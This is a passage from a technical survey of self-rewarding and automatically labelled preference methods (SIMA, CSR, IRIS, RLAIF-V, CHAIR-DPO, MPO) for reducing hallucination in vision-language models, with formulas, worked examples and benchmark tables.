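On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% before the loop to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The average length of the answers also more than doubled, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and they conclude that the training mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

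The loop is attractive because the judge can improve along with the model, whereas the reward model in RLHF stays frozen. Over two rounds, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But training on examples of judging, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered using human rankings, had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so people contributed far more to the judge's quality than self-training did. The wording of the judging prompt also mattered a great deal. With a different five-point scale, the model without the judging examples agreed with people only 26.6% of the time, instead of 65.1%.

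### Judges that neglect the picture

If the judge relies too little on the image, it will tend to prefer answers that also rely too little on it, and DPO will make those answers more likely.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this by removing the image from the judge's input. On one human-preference dataset, LLaVA-1.5-13B picked the answer people preferred 56.2% of the time with the image and 53.3% without it. GPT-4o fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without the image. The dataset may partly explain these small differences, since it is often possible to tell which answer people preferred from the text alone.

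But Zou and colleagues also found a more specific fault, which they call informativeness bias. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning richer in explanation and detail, regardless of whether it was correct. As a judge, GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate when people had rejected the more informative answer than when they had preferred it. Length explains only part of this gap, which was still 44.6 points when the answers were equally long.

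In one example, a user asked for the name of a park in a picture. One answer said that the name wasn't visible, while the other invented a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The model judging the answers chose the invented name, although it correctly said that the picture didn't show the name when it answered the question itself. It could read the picture well enough, but being asked to compare two answers led it to prefer the one that gave more information.

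This bias matters for self-training because it favours the confident, detailed guesses that hallucination researchers try to remove. It also means that a good judge may need a different task rather than better visual perception. Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image, then compare each candidate with the corrected version. This reduced the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, also look for a training signal in the gap between a model's ability to write answers and its ability to tell them apart.

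*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), later published as *Vision-SR1*, separates perception from reasoning during reinforcement learning. The model writes down what it sees, then its reasoning, then its answer, and rewards itself for the visual part. The stated rationale is that a model rewarded only for its final answer can ignore the image and guess from the text. Overall results were worse without the visual reward, although that comparison also removed the method's way of combining several rewards.

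### SIMA: a critic with a reference answer

*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, May 2024) introduces SIMA, which gives the judge much more help. SIMA uses 17,000 prompts from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. LLaVA-1.5 answers each prompt twice, once by always choosing the most probable next token and once by random sampling. The same model then picks the better answer and is trained on the pairs with ordinary DPO.

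The critic prompt for this choice contains the image, the question, both answers and the reference answer from LLaVA's data. The criteria are whether an answer correctly describes the objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. Two worked examples show the model how to compare answers and state its verdict.

The reference answer makes the judging easier but much less independent. All three criteria measure how well an answer agrees with the reference, so the model could apply them by comparing the texts and ignoring the picture. GPT-4 wrote these references with the help of human labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues defend their use on the grounds that LLaVA had already trained on them. SIMA adds no new data, but its preference signal still contains outside knowledge about each image. Under its prompt, the critic must also mark down objects that the reference doesn't mention,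 so it can count a correct detail as a mistake.

In a useful control experiment, DPO uses the same kind of reference answer directly as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The CHAIR column shows the share of captions that mention an object not in the image.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR (lower is better) | MMHal-Bench (higher is better) | LLaVA-Bench (higher is better) |
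|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 2.04 | 63.4 |
| Reference as the chosen answer | 47.3% | 2.00 | 64.7 |
| SIMA without the three criteria | 41.5% | 2.12 | 63.3 |
| SIMA | 40.9% | 2.30 | 66.1 |

The reference answers were more useful for judging answers than as answers to imitate. This is good evidence that a model learns best from answers it could have written itself. But LLaVA had already learned what it could from imitating these references during fine-tuning, which probably put the control at a disadvantage.

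The criteria added little on CHAIR, where the simpler prompt achieved 9.3 of the 9.9 points, but they account for most of the gain on the other two tests. They also made LLaVA's verdicts more reliable. On 500 pairs that Wang, Chen and colleagues judged by hand, LLaVA's agreement with the human verdicts rose from 78.2% to 89.8% when the prompt included the criteria. GPT-4V agreed on 95.6%. LLaVA's figures are far above what Zou and colleagues measured for a larger LLaVA-1.5, presumably because SIMA's critic has a reference answer to compare with, although the two tests also contain different kinds of pairs.

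One printed example, a picture of a fruit market, shows how unreliable the judging can be. Without the criteria, the model wrote that the first answer mentions a phone and a backpack that are missing from the reference, called the second answer more accurate, and then chose the first. With the criteria, it chose the second. Both verdicts were wrong about the backpack, which appears in the reference and in both answers.

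The benefit was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose CHAIR score fell only from 48.6% to 45.8%. After two further rounds, each with 17,000 newly drawn prompts, the score was 45.4%. SIMA also raised scores on image sequences, which its training did not cover.

More random sampling had mixed effects. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that it improves performance, and the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.11 to 2.30 between the lowest and highest settings. But the CHAIR score got slightly worse, going from 40.2% to 40.9%.

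### CSR: the model's own confidence and CLIP

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduced CSR in the same month that SIMA appeared, and shares a first author with POVID. CSR doesn't use reference answers. Zhou, Fan and colleagues argue that a self-rewarding model will overlook the image both when it generates answers and when it scores them, so they add a score from CLIP to the scoring step.

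CSR scores each sentence as the model writes it. The first part of the reward is the model's own probability for the sentence *s*, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ given the image and question *x*:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The second part measures how well the sentence matches the image *v*. CLIP turns each of them into a list of numbers, $F_I(v)$ and $F_T(s)$, and the cosine between the two lists is higher when they point in similar directions:

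$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(F_I(v), F_T(s)),\, 0\big)$$

The reward is a weighted sum, in which Zhou, Fan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9:

$$R(s) = \lambda\, R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\, R_T(s)$$

Each round then works as follows:

1. The model writes several candidates for the first sentence of an answer.
2. CSR scores them and keeps some of the best and some of the worst.
3. The model continues each of these with candidates for the next sentence, and the scoring repeats until the answers are complete.
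4. CSR adds up the rewards of the sentences in each answer. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest total the rejected one.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with the model from the previous round as the reference model.

Keeping the worst sentences as well as the best produces rejected answers that the model might actually write. Zhou, Fan and colleagues found, using 500 samples, that LLaVA assigned a lower probability to answers corrupted by GPT-4 than to these rejected answers. They take this as partial support for the idea that a model can too easily distinguish outside errors from its own answers.

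### Scoring two sentences by hand

Suppose a photograph shows a kettle on a kitchen counter and no microwave. The model scores two eight-token sentences, one mentioning a kettle and the other a microwave. It gives the microwave sentence a higher probability because kitchens often have microwaves, but the kettle sentence has a higher CLIP score for the image.

| | "A kettle stands on the counter." | "A microwave stands on the counter." |
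|---|---|---|
| Probability of each token | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Own probability, $R_T$ | 0.7⁸ = 0.058 | 0.8⁸ = 0.168 |
| Cosine from CLIP | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Image match, $R_I$ | 27 | 24 |
| Reward with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 24.306 | 21.617 |

The kettle sentence gets the higher total, but the model's own probabilities barely affect the totals, adding 0.006 to one and 0.017 to the other. Even a sentence with a probability of 1 would gain only 0.1, which a difference of about 0.001 in the CLIP cosine could cancel. As printed, the formula therefore ranks sentences almost entirely by CLIP.

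The experiments can't have used the formula exactly as printed. Zhou, Fan and colleagues report average rewards between 0.45 and 0.51, whereas the formula would normally give values in the twenties for a single sentence. They must have rescaled something, but they don't explain how.

Without the factor of 100, the kettle would score 0.249 and the microwave 0.233, and the model's confidence in the microwave would cancel about two fifths of the kettle's lead in CLIP score. With equal weights, the microwave would score higher, at 0.204 to 0.164. The scale and the weight can thus decide which sentence the model learns to prefer.

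Both parts of the reward also depend on length. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so at 0.8 per token a twenty-token sentence has a probability of only 0.012, which favours short sentences. But an answer's total reward grows with every extra sentence, even a false one, because no sentence can have a negative reward.

### What CSR achieved

Zhou, Fan and colleagues used the same roughly 13,000 prompts with images from LLaVA's data in every round. They compared CSR with plain self-rewarding, in which LLaVA-1.5 picks the better of two of its own answers. The last column averages twelve scores from ten benchmarks on a 100-point scale, with the two CHAIR scores subtracted from 100 so that higher is better.

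| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR, captions with an absent object | LLaVA-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 63.4 | 66.6 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 24.0% | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| CSR, round 1 | 26.6% | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| CSR, round 2 | 23.0% | 70.4 | 71.7 |
| CSR, round 3 | 21.0% | 71.1 | 72.1 |

Plain self-rewarding did surprisingly well on CHAIR, given how poorly LLaVA-1.5 judges other models' answers. But it made the model worse on LLaVA-Bench, and the 13B model's score also fell, from 70.7 to 65.6. Shorter descriptions could explain both changes, though the paper gives no answer lengths for this version. CSR's clearest advantage is that it both reduced hallucination and improved general answers.

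Shorter answers explain little of CSR's improvement. The average length of the 7B model's answers fell from 89 to 83, far too little to explain why the share of captions with a false object fell by more than half. The 13B model's answers grew from 90 to 108, and its CHAIR score still fell from 48.3% to 28.0%.

The average score rose by 4.4, 0.7 and 0.4 points over the three rounds, so about four fifths of the gain came in the first. As training went on, the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers moved closer together. Zhou, Fan and colleagues consider these harder pairs better for learning, but the shrinking gains are equally consistent with the model having less to learn from them.

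They also trained Vila 7B, which had fewer hallucinations to begin with. Its average score rose by 3.4%, less than half of LLaVA's improvement, and the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell only from 31.0% to 28.0%. Most of the benefit was on MM-Vet, where its score rose from 34.9 to 39.8, and on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, where its accuracy rose from 57.8% to 62.7%.

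SIMA's CHAIR scores are not comparable with CSR's, because SIMA's developers used 5,000 pairs of images and questions and CSR's used 500 images. The two papers also report different results for POVID, which lowered the share of false captions by 2.4 percentage points in one and 13.6 in the other.

### How much of the signal is the model's own

The ablation tests each part of the reward alone. Here the average combines the same twelve scores, and $\lambda$ is the weight on CLIP.

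| Reward, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| No training | 66.61 |
| Own probability only ($\lambda = 0$) | 68.46 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 69.31 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 70.77 |
| $\lambda = 0.9$ (CSR) | 72.39 |
| CLIP only ($\lambda = 1$) | 67.49 |

(The ablation gives 72.39 for CSR, but the individual scores after three rounds average 72.09.)

Results improve steadily as CLIP's weight rises to 0.9, then fall by almost five points when the model's own probability is removed. This drop is further evidence of rescaling, because under the printed formula the last two rows would be nearly the same method. It also suggests that the model's own probability adds something CLIP can't, perhaps by filtering out clumsy sentences that contain the right words. The combination also does best on the 13B model, scoring 71.95 against 68.12 for the model's own probability alone and 69.23 for CLIP alone, although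 there CLIP was the better of the two.

CSR is therefore only partly self-improvement. The model writes all the answers without reference answers, which makes CSR more independent than SIMA in that respect. But the part of the reward that checks answers against the image comes from a second model, trained on image-text pairs. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) drops the model's own judgement and ranks answers by CLIP alone. It reports notable gains, whereas CLIP alone gave a weak result in CSR's ablation, so how the candidates are generated probably matters too.

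### The theory and what CLIP can miss

Zhou, Fan and colleagues also offer a proof that an image score can help. They treat images, questions and answers as lists of numbers, and assume that the model's answer is a linear mix of the image $x_v$ and the question $x_t$, plus noise. The score for the model's own preference falls with the distance from that mix. The answer with the highest combined reward is then

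$$y_w = V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t + c\,\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\, s(x_v)$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the weights the model gives to image and question, $s(x_v)$ is the part of the image that CLIP shares with text, and *c* is a constant. The image score therefore adds an extra dose of the image to the answer the model would have given anyway.

In this part of the paper, $\lambda$ is the weight on the model's own score and $1-\lambda$ is the weight on CLIP, whereas the reward formula swaps the two. The experiments give CLIP a weight of 0.9, so $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Using the reward formula's definition, with $\lambda$ as 0.9, would give about 0.11 instead.

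The theorem shows that if a model relies mostly on text when the correct answer depends mostly on the image, some weight on the image score gives a smaller expected error than using no image score. It does not identify that weight, and the proof assumes that CLIP has learned the link between images and text from unlimited data.

Real CLIP scores are less dependable. CLIP shares LLaVA's image encoder, and probably its blind spots. It also gives a whole sentence a single score, which one wrong word in a long, otherwise accurate sentence may hardly change. A measure of overall similarity is poorly suited to distinguishing "a dog to the left of a cat" from "a cat to the left of a dog", which contain the same words, or to checking counts. CHAIR checks only objects, so it could not show whether CSR leaves errors of position or number uncorrected.

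### IRIS: ranking by implicit reward

In *IRIS*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) rank answers by DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become from one version of a model to the next. They need neither CLIP nor a critic prompt. They argue that a critic's verdict or a score out of five loses fine differences that these probabilities preserve.

The procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning on the 5,700 human-corrected answers in the RLHF-V dataset. In each later round, the model writes five answers to each prompt. Let $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the current model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the version before the latest stage of training. An answer *y* with |*y*| tokens has the reward

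$$r_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid v, x)}$$

where *v* is the image and *x* the question. A second reward, $r_{\text{text}}$, uses the same formula without the image. If $r_{\text{text}}$ is the larger of the two, the answer has gained more support from text than from the picture, and it receives a penalty:

$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

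An answer with an image reward of 0.10 and a text reward of 0.04 scores 0.10, its image reward. Another answer has an image reward of 0.12 but a text reward of 0.20. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the setting in the experiments, it scores 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.064, which puts it below the first. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form the pair.

Li, Yan and colleagues describe this as alignment without external feedback, which is true only of the ranking itself. In the first round, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the original LLaVA and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the model after fine-tuning on the human corrections. The reward favours answers that the corrections made more probable, so it indirectly reflects human judgement. Later, the corrected answer also replaces the model's choice when a pair clearly conflicts with it or the lengths of the two answers look suspicious.

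The next table shows the share of Object HalBench answers that mention an object that is not in the image. The human pairs come from RLHF-V, and the starting point is the model before any preference training.

| Preference pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuned on corrections first | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | no | 43.3% | 31.0% | 27.3% |
| Human | yes | 24.0% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
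| The model's own answers | no | 43.3% | 23.6% | 18.3% |
| The model's own answers | yes | 24.0% | 17.3% | 8.6% |

In the full procedure, the human corrections brought the largest drop, from 43.3% to 24.0%, before the model had ranked any answers. After that, two rounds with the model's own answers did much better than two rounds with the fixed human pairs. The third row omits the fine-tuning stage, so the old and new models are identical in the first round and every answer should have a reward of zero. The paper doesn't explain how the answers were ranked in that case.

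How much the ranking depends on the picture is also doubtful. After two rounds, the share was 14.1% when the ranking used only the image reward and 15.2% when it used only the text reward, which doesn't involve the image. The combined score did better, at 8.6%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination was 14.5% with the image reward and 11.3% with the combined score. But a separate series of tests gave 12.8% with $\gamma$ set to zero, which also leaves only the image reward. About half of the advantage on AMBER could therefore be variation between runs. Much of the overall improvement depends on an extra term in the loss, which compares the original picture with a noisy copy.

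General ability, as measured by LLaVA-Bench, rose from 55.7 to 56.4 after the second round and fell to 53.2 after the third. The complex reasoning score had already dropped from 64.8 to 57.5 by the second round, but a higher conversation score kept the total from falling.

The strongest practical argument for IRIS is its speed. It generated and ranked the answers in 0.26 hours per 1,000 prompts on eight processors. Li, Yan and colleagues compare this with about three hours, on different hardware, for a method that splits each answer into claims and has a larger model check each one.

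## Preference pairs from checking claims, objects and final answers

A judge that compares two long answers has to weigh many details at once, and Zou and colleagues found that models often just favour the answer that sounds more informative. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the overall judgement with small checks with definite results, such as whether a single claim is true, whether an object detector finds the objects an answer mentions, or whether the final answer is correct. A simple rule then turns the results into preference pairs.

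### RLAIF-V: counting rejected claims

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, check answers one claim at a time. The project shares its first author with RLHF-V but uses no human labels and no proprietary model to make its pairs. It works in these steps:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same image and question. The prompt and sampling settings stay the same, and only the random seed changes.
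2. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, splits each answer into single claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question.
3. An open vision-language model, the labeller, looks at the image and answers each question. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
4. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen one. Ties produce no pair, and each question supplies at most two pairs.

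Suppose the model describes a photograph of a harbour like this: "Two boats lie at a wooden pier. A man in a yellow coat is mending a net, and a dog sleeps beside him. It is a peaceful scene." The last sentence is an opinion and drops out. The rest might give these five questions, with invented probabilities:

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there two boats at the pier? | 0.95 | 0.04 | no |
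| Is the pier wooden? | 0.90 | 0.08 | no |
| Is a man mending a net? | 0.81 | 0.17 | no |
| Is the man's coat yellow? | 0.44 | 0.53 | yes |
| Is a dog sleeping beside the man? | 0.12 | 0.86 | yes |

The answer scores −2. If another answer leaves out the dog but also calls the coat yellow, it scores −1 and becomes the chosen answer. The coat error counts as much as the dog error, although the labeller was nearly undecided about the coat.

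Counting errors favours short answers. A description with two rejected claims out of ten loses to a description with one out of three, even though a smaller share of the longer description is wrong. Yu and colleagues tried ranking by the share of rejected claims instead, but after training, 27.1% of Object HalBench answers mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 13.3% when they ranked by the count. They therefore kept the count and discarded pairs with very short chosen answers until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word.

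This prevents the model from learning simply to write less, but does not stop the model from padding its answers with remarks that nobody can check. When asked about the colours in a picture of a room, one trained model mentioned whites, beiges and "pops of color" from the artwork, then praised the room's elegance. GPT-4V named the blues, greens, yellows and purple in the artwork.

Yu and colleagues trained the model in four rounds, each with 4,000 questions, to keep the pairs from becoming outdated as the model changed. At the start of each round, the latest version of the model wrote new answers and the labeller checked them. For a 7B model, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors and training took six hours.

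### Testing the parts of RLAIF-V

The most important comparison is between checking single claims and scoring whole answers. To score whole answers, Yu and colleagues gave the same labeller a prompt that awards points for accuracy and helpfulness. People agreed with 66.7% of the pairs made this way and 96.7% of those made by checking single claims. A pair counted as correct if the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one, so ties raised both figures. If a third of the pairs were ties, choosing at random would also give 66.7%. The percentages would fit a sample of just 30 pairs, but the difference is too large to be an accident of sampling.

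Training on the whole-answer scores lowered the share of Object HalBench answers with a false object only slightly, from 54.5% for the original LLaVA-1.5 to 53.1%, whereas claim checking lowered it to 20.6%. Training on the same amount of VLFeedback data, with its GPT-4V ratings, lowered it to 37.9%. The labeller still matters, because replacing the 34B labeller with a 12B one raised the share to 33.0% and lowered agreement with people to 90.0%.

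Sampling both answers under the same conditions also made a large difference. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues applied the full method to the questions from the RLHF-V dataset and got 10.1% on Object HalBench. When they replaced the chosen answers with the dataset's human-corrected ones, they got 25.7%, although the human answers were more accurate. They suspect the model learned superficial differences between the two sources instead of differences in accuracy. The original RLHF-V pairs gave 28.5%.

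The RLHF-V pairs had another disadvantage here, since LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote none of the answers that people corrected. Muffin and the original LLaVA wrote about two thirds of them, and neither makes mistakes similar to LLaVA-1.5's. Across the eight categories of MMHal-Bench, their scores correlated at about −0.1 with LLaVA-1.5's.

Yet a model can learn from another model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues trained four other models on the preference pairs that OmniLMM, a 12B model, wrote and labelled in its first round. Hallucination fell in all four, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. Both answers in each pair come from the same model, so they differ little in style. This similarity may matter more than whether the model being trained wrote the answers.

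### Results with a larger labeller and with self-labelling

Yu and colleagues used the 34B version of LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) to label LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, while OmniLMM labelled its own answers. The human check uses the same 146 questions as RLHF-V. The last row shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to GPT-4V's on a new test, RefoMB.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | After RLAIF-V | OmniLMM-12B | After RLAIF-V | GPT-4V |
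|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Human check, answers with a hallucination | 67.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 63.5% | 32.3% | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| MMStar (higher is better) | 33.3 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| RefoMB, overall wins against GPT-4V (higher is better) | 16.2% | 22.5% | 18.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |

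The paper's title includes the phrase "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness", and after training, OmniLMM did hallucinate less than GPT-4V on Object HalBench and in the human check. GPT-4V still did better on MMHal-Bench and was much stronger in general ability. The small gains on MMStar suggest that the training preserved OmniLMM's general ability but did not improve it much.

The human check is the most convincing evidence because people looked for errors of every kind. It also shows how much Object HalBench overstates the method's benefit. LLaVA-1.5's rate of false objects fell by four fifths on that benchmark, but its overall hallucination rate in the human check fell by only a third.

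After training, the model can also help select answers. Yu and colleagues had the 7B model write 32 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest average DPO reward per token. This lowered the hallucination rate in the human check from 44.5% to 39.7%, but the model had to write 32 answers per question instead of one.

### Why judging a claim is easier than writing an answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B ended up with fewer hallucinations than its labeller, whose hallucination rate was 12.6% on Object HalBench and 53.4% in the human check. OmniLMM improved without a stronger vision-language model. Both results imply that a model can detect errors it would make itself.

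Yu and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of whole answers, where the other statements make a wrong one harder to spot. Context probably matters too, since a model that has just described a man mending a net on a pier may add a dog because it suits the scene. Asking about the dog separately removes most of that text and leaves only two possible answers. Zou and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.6-34B judged whole answers slightly better without the image than with it, but a labeller of the same family and size produced a useful signal here from single claims.

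Ranking also tolerates many labelling mistakes. A labeller that answers "yes" too readily will miss errors in both answers, but the counts can still rank them correctly. The method fails when the labeller makes the same mistake as the writer. If the image encoder cannot distinguish a dog from a coiled rope, the model will probably mistake the rope for a dog both when it describes the picture and when it checks the claim. The count also does not penalise an answer for leaving something out.

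### CHAIR-DPO: ranking by detected objects

An object detector can check answers without a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) introduce CHAIR-DPO, which uses the CHAIR score as the preference signal. The model writes two answers to a question from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. A detector called DETR lists the objects it finds in the image, replacing the human labels that CHAIR normally needs. The chosen answer is the one with the smaller share of mentioned objects that are not on the list. For example, a user asks what a footballer is doing with the ball. In one answer, he is sending it towards a bench where the coach is sitting, and in the other, he is passing it to a teammate. The detector finds no bench, so the second answer is chosen. The score covers only objects, so it would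 not change if he were actually shooting at goal.

Compagnoni and colleagues discarded the nearly 90% of pairs that were ties, leaving about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B, which combines the LLaVA design with the newer language model Llama 3.1. They then trained with ordinary DPO at three values of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model.

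| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, objects covered (higher is better) | Object HalBench, answers with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 18.4% | 48.7% | 20.1% |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 16.2% | 47.4% | 13.1% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 14.7% | 46.6% | 8.6% |

Each time hallucination fell, the model mentioned a smaller share of the objects actually in the image. This also happened, to a lesser extent, with LLaVA-MORE-8B, whose hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 38.4% to 14.2% while its coverage fell from 53.2% to 49.7%.

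A sample description shows both effects. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated two other people and a chair in a picture of a woman painting a wall. After training, it left them out and added that she wears glasses. But it also dropped a couch, which Compagnoni and colleagues don't list among the original errors.

### Training on the quantity that the test measures

CHAIR-DPO trains a model to lower its CHAIR score, then uses CHAIR to measure the improvement. The detector uses the same 80 COCO categories as the CHAIR test and Object HalBench, and Compagnoni and colleagues match words to those categories with the synonym list from the original CHAIR code. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show that the model has become more faithful to the picture. The evaluation is still legitimate, because the detector never supplies the labels for the test images, and AMBER has its own images and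 annotations.

A model can lower its CHAIR score without recognising objects more accurately. It can leave out objects it is unsure of, which is consistent with the fall in coverage, or repeat the names of real objects, since every mention counts towards the score. For example, an answer with one false mention out of four scores 25%, and two more mentions of a man who is in the image lower the score to 17%.

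The loss of coverage was modest compared with that of REVERSE, a rival method trained on data from GPT-4. REVERSE lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER to 10.2%, but its descriptions covered only 26.9% of the objects. *MDPO* shows that a model can hallucinate less without losing coverage. In the same comparison, it reduced the hallucination rate to 24.5% and raised coverage slightly, to 52.4%.

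Tests of other abilities are a better guide to whether the training did harm, and the two models' results differ. With $\beta = 0.2$, LLaVA-1.5's MME cognition score rose from 314.6 to 375.0, while its accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, fell from 56.4% to 54.7%. LLaVA-MORE's scores fell on most tests, including from 39.4 to 36.8 on MMMU. Compagnoni and colleagues consider these losses acceptable in exchange for fewer hallucinations, though someone who needs help with diagrams might disagree.

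RLAIF-V is less exposed to this problem because its labeller checks claims of any kind and people also evaluated the results. Still, its method counts false claims, so it will naturally look best on tests that do the same.

### Mixed Preference Optimization: checking the final answer

In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used known correct answers to mathematics and science problems to train InternVL2, a family of open vision-language models. Their method, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), addresses the tendency of many open models at the time to give worse answers when they reasoned step by step. InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 on MathVista when it answered directly and 56.8 when it reasoned first.

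They blame supervised fine-tuning. During training, the model predicts each word from correct preceding text, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. This mismatch matters more in longer answers.

Wang and colleagues built two kinds of preference pairs. For one kind, about 2.5 million pairs, the model wrote up to 32 solutions to each question with a known answer. Solutions that reached the right result could become chosen answers, and those with a wrong or unclear result could become rejected ones. They left out everyday questions about photographs, because the reference answer is often a single word and an automatic check would reject a correct synonym.

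This check is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute, but it does not examine the reasoning. On a question with four options, a model that guesses will be right in about eight of 32 attempts, and those eight solutions could all become chosen answers. In one example, the question is why somebody might own a teddy bear with a ribbon, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. In the chosen solution, the model rejects the option that the owner is a child and picks the one marked correct, that the bear was a gift and the owner likes art, though the picture can hardly show which is right.

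The other 750,000 pairs cover questions without a clear reference answer. Wang and colleagues use the model's own answer as the chosen one. To get the rejected answer, they cut the chosen one in half and have the model complete it without the image. This resembles BDHS, which cuts every sentence and hides most of the image. In one pair, both answers place a woman in a public park. In the chosen answer, the model cites the design of the bench, while in the continuation written without the image, it reasons that a private garden would be unlikely to have one. The rejected answer isn't wrong, but it relies on general knowledge instead of the picture.

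Cutting halfway lowered the share of Object HalBench answers with a false object to 7.6%, compared with 9.3% when the model kept the first quarter and 11.6% when it kept three quarters. An early cut makes the rejected answer too obviously worse, while a late cut leaves the two answers too similar.

*BTS* (November 2026) still uses answers written without the image, but it pairs each one with a reference answer and discards the pair if the blind answer contains the reference. This removes cases in which the model guessed correctly. MPO does not filter its continuations this way.

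### The combined loss

When Wang and colleagues trained on their large dataset with DPO alone, the model sometimes repeated itself or gave nonsensical reasoning. They therefore combined three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gen}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w) - \delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta - \beta\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gen}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

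The DPO loss compares the two answers. The quality loss compares each answer's reward, $\beta\rho$, separately with $\delta$, a running average of earlier rewards. The generation loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, divided by the answer's length.

The earlier example, in which log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave the same DPO loss as −1 and −6, shows what each part adds. If $\delta$ is 0, the quality loss is slightly lower in the first case (1.15) than in the second (1.18). Once $\delta$ has settled midway between the two rewards, the quality loss is 1.15 in both cases, and only the generation loss still favours making the chosen answer more probable.

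Experiments on M3CoT, a set of science and common-sense problems, suggest the same conclusion. InternVL2-8B was trained on pairs made from M3CoT's own training questions.

| Training of InternVL2-8B | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| DPO and generation loss | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| MPO | 77.7 | 79.1 |

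DPO alone raised the scores both with and without reasoning, but the model scored lower when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. With the generation loss added, it scored higher when it reasoned first. Adding the quality loss as well raised the score with reasoning by only 0.2 points, so DPO with the generation loss does nearly as well. On the full dataset, that combination beat MPO on MM-Vet, 58.3 to 56.2, but scored lower on two mathematics tests.

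### Results of MPO

MathVision is another test of mathematics with images. All scores are higher for better models.

| Test | InternVL2-8B | After MPO | InternVL2-76B | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 79.2 | 65.4 | 82.0 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| MathVision | 20.4 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 30.6 |
| MMMU | 51.2 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| MM-Vet | 54.2 | 56.2 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
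| MMHal-Bench, 0 to 6 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

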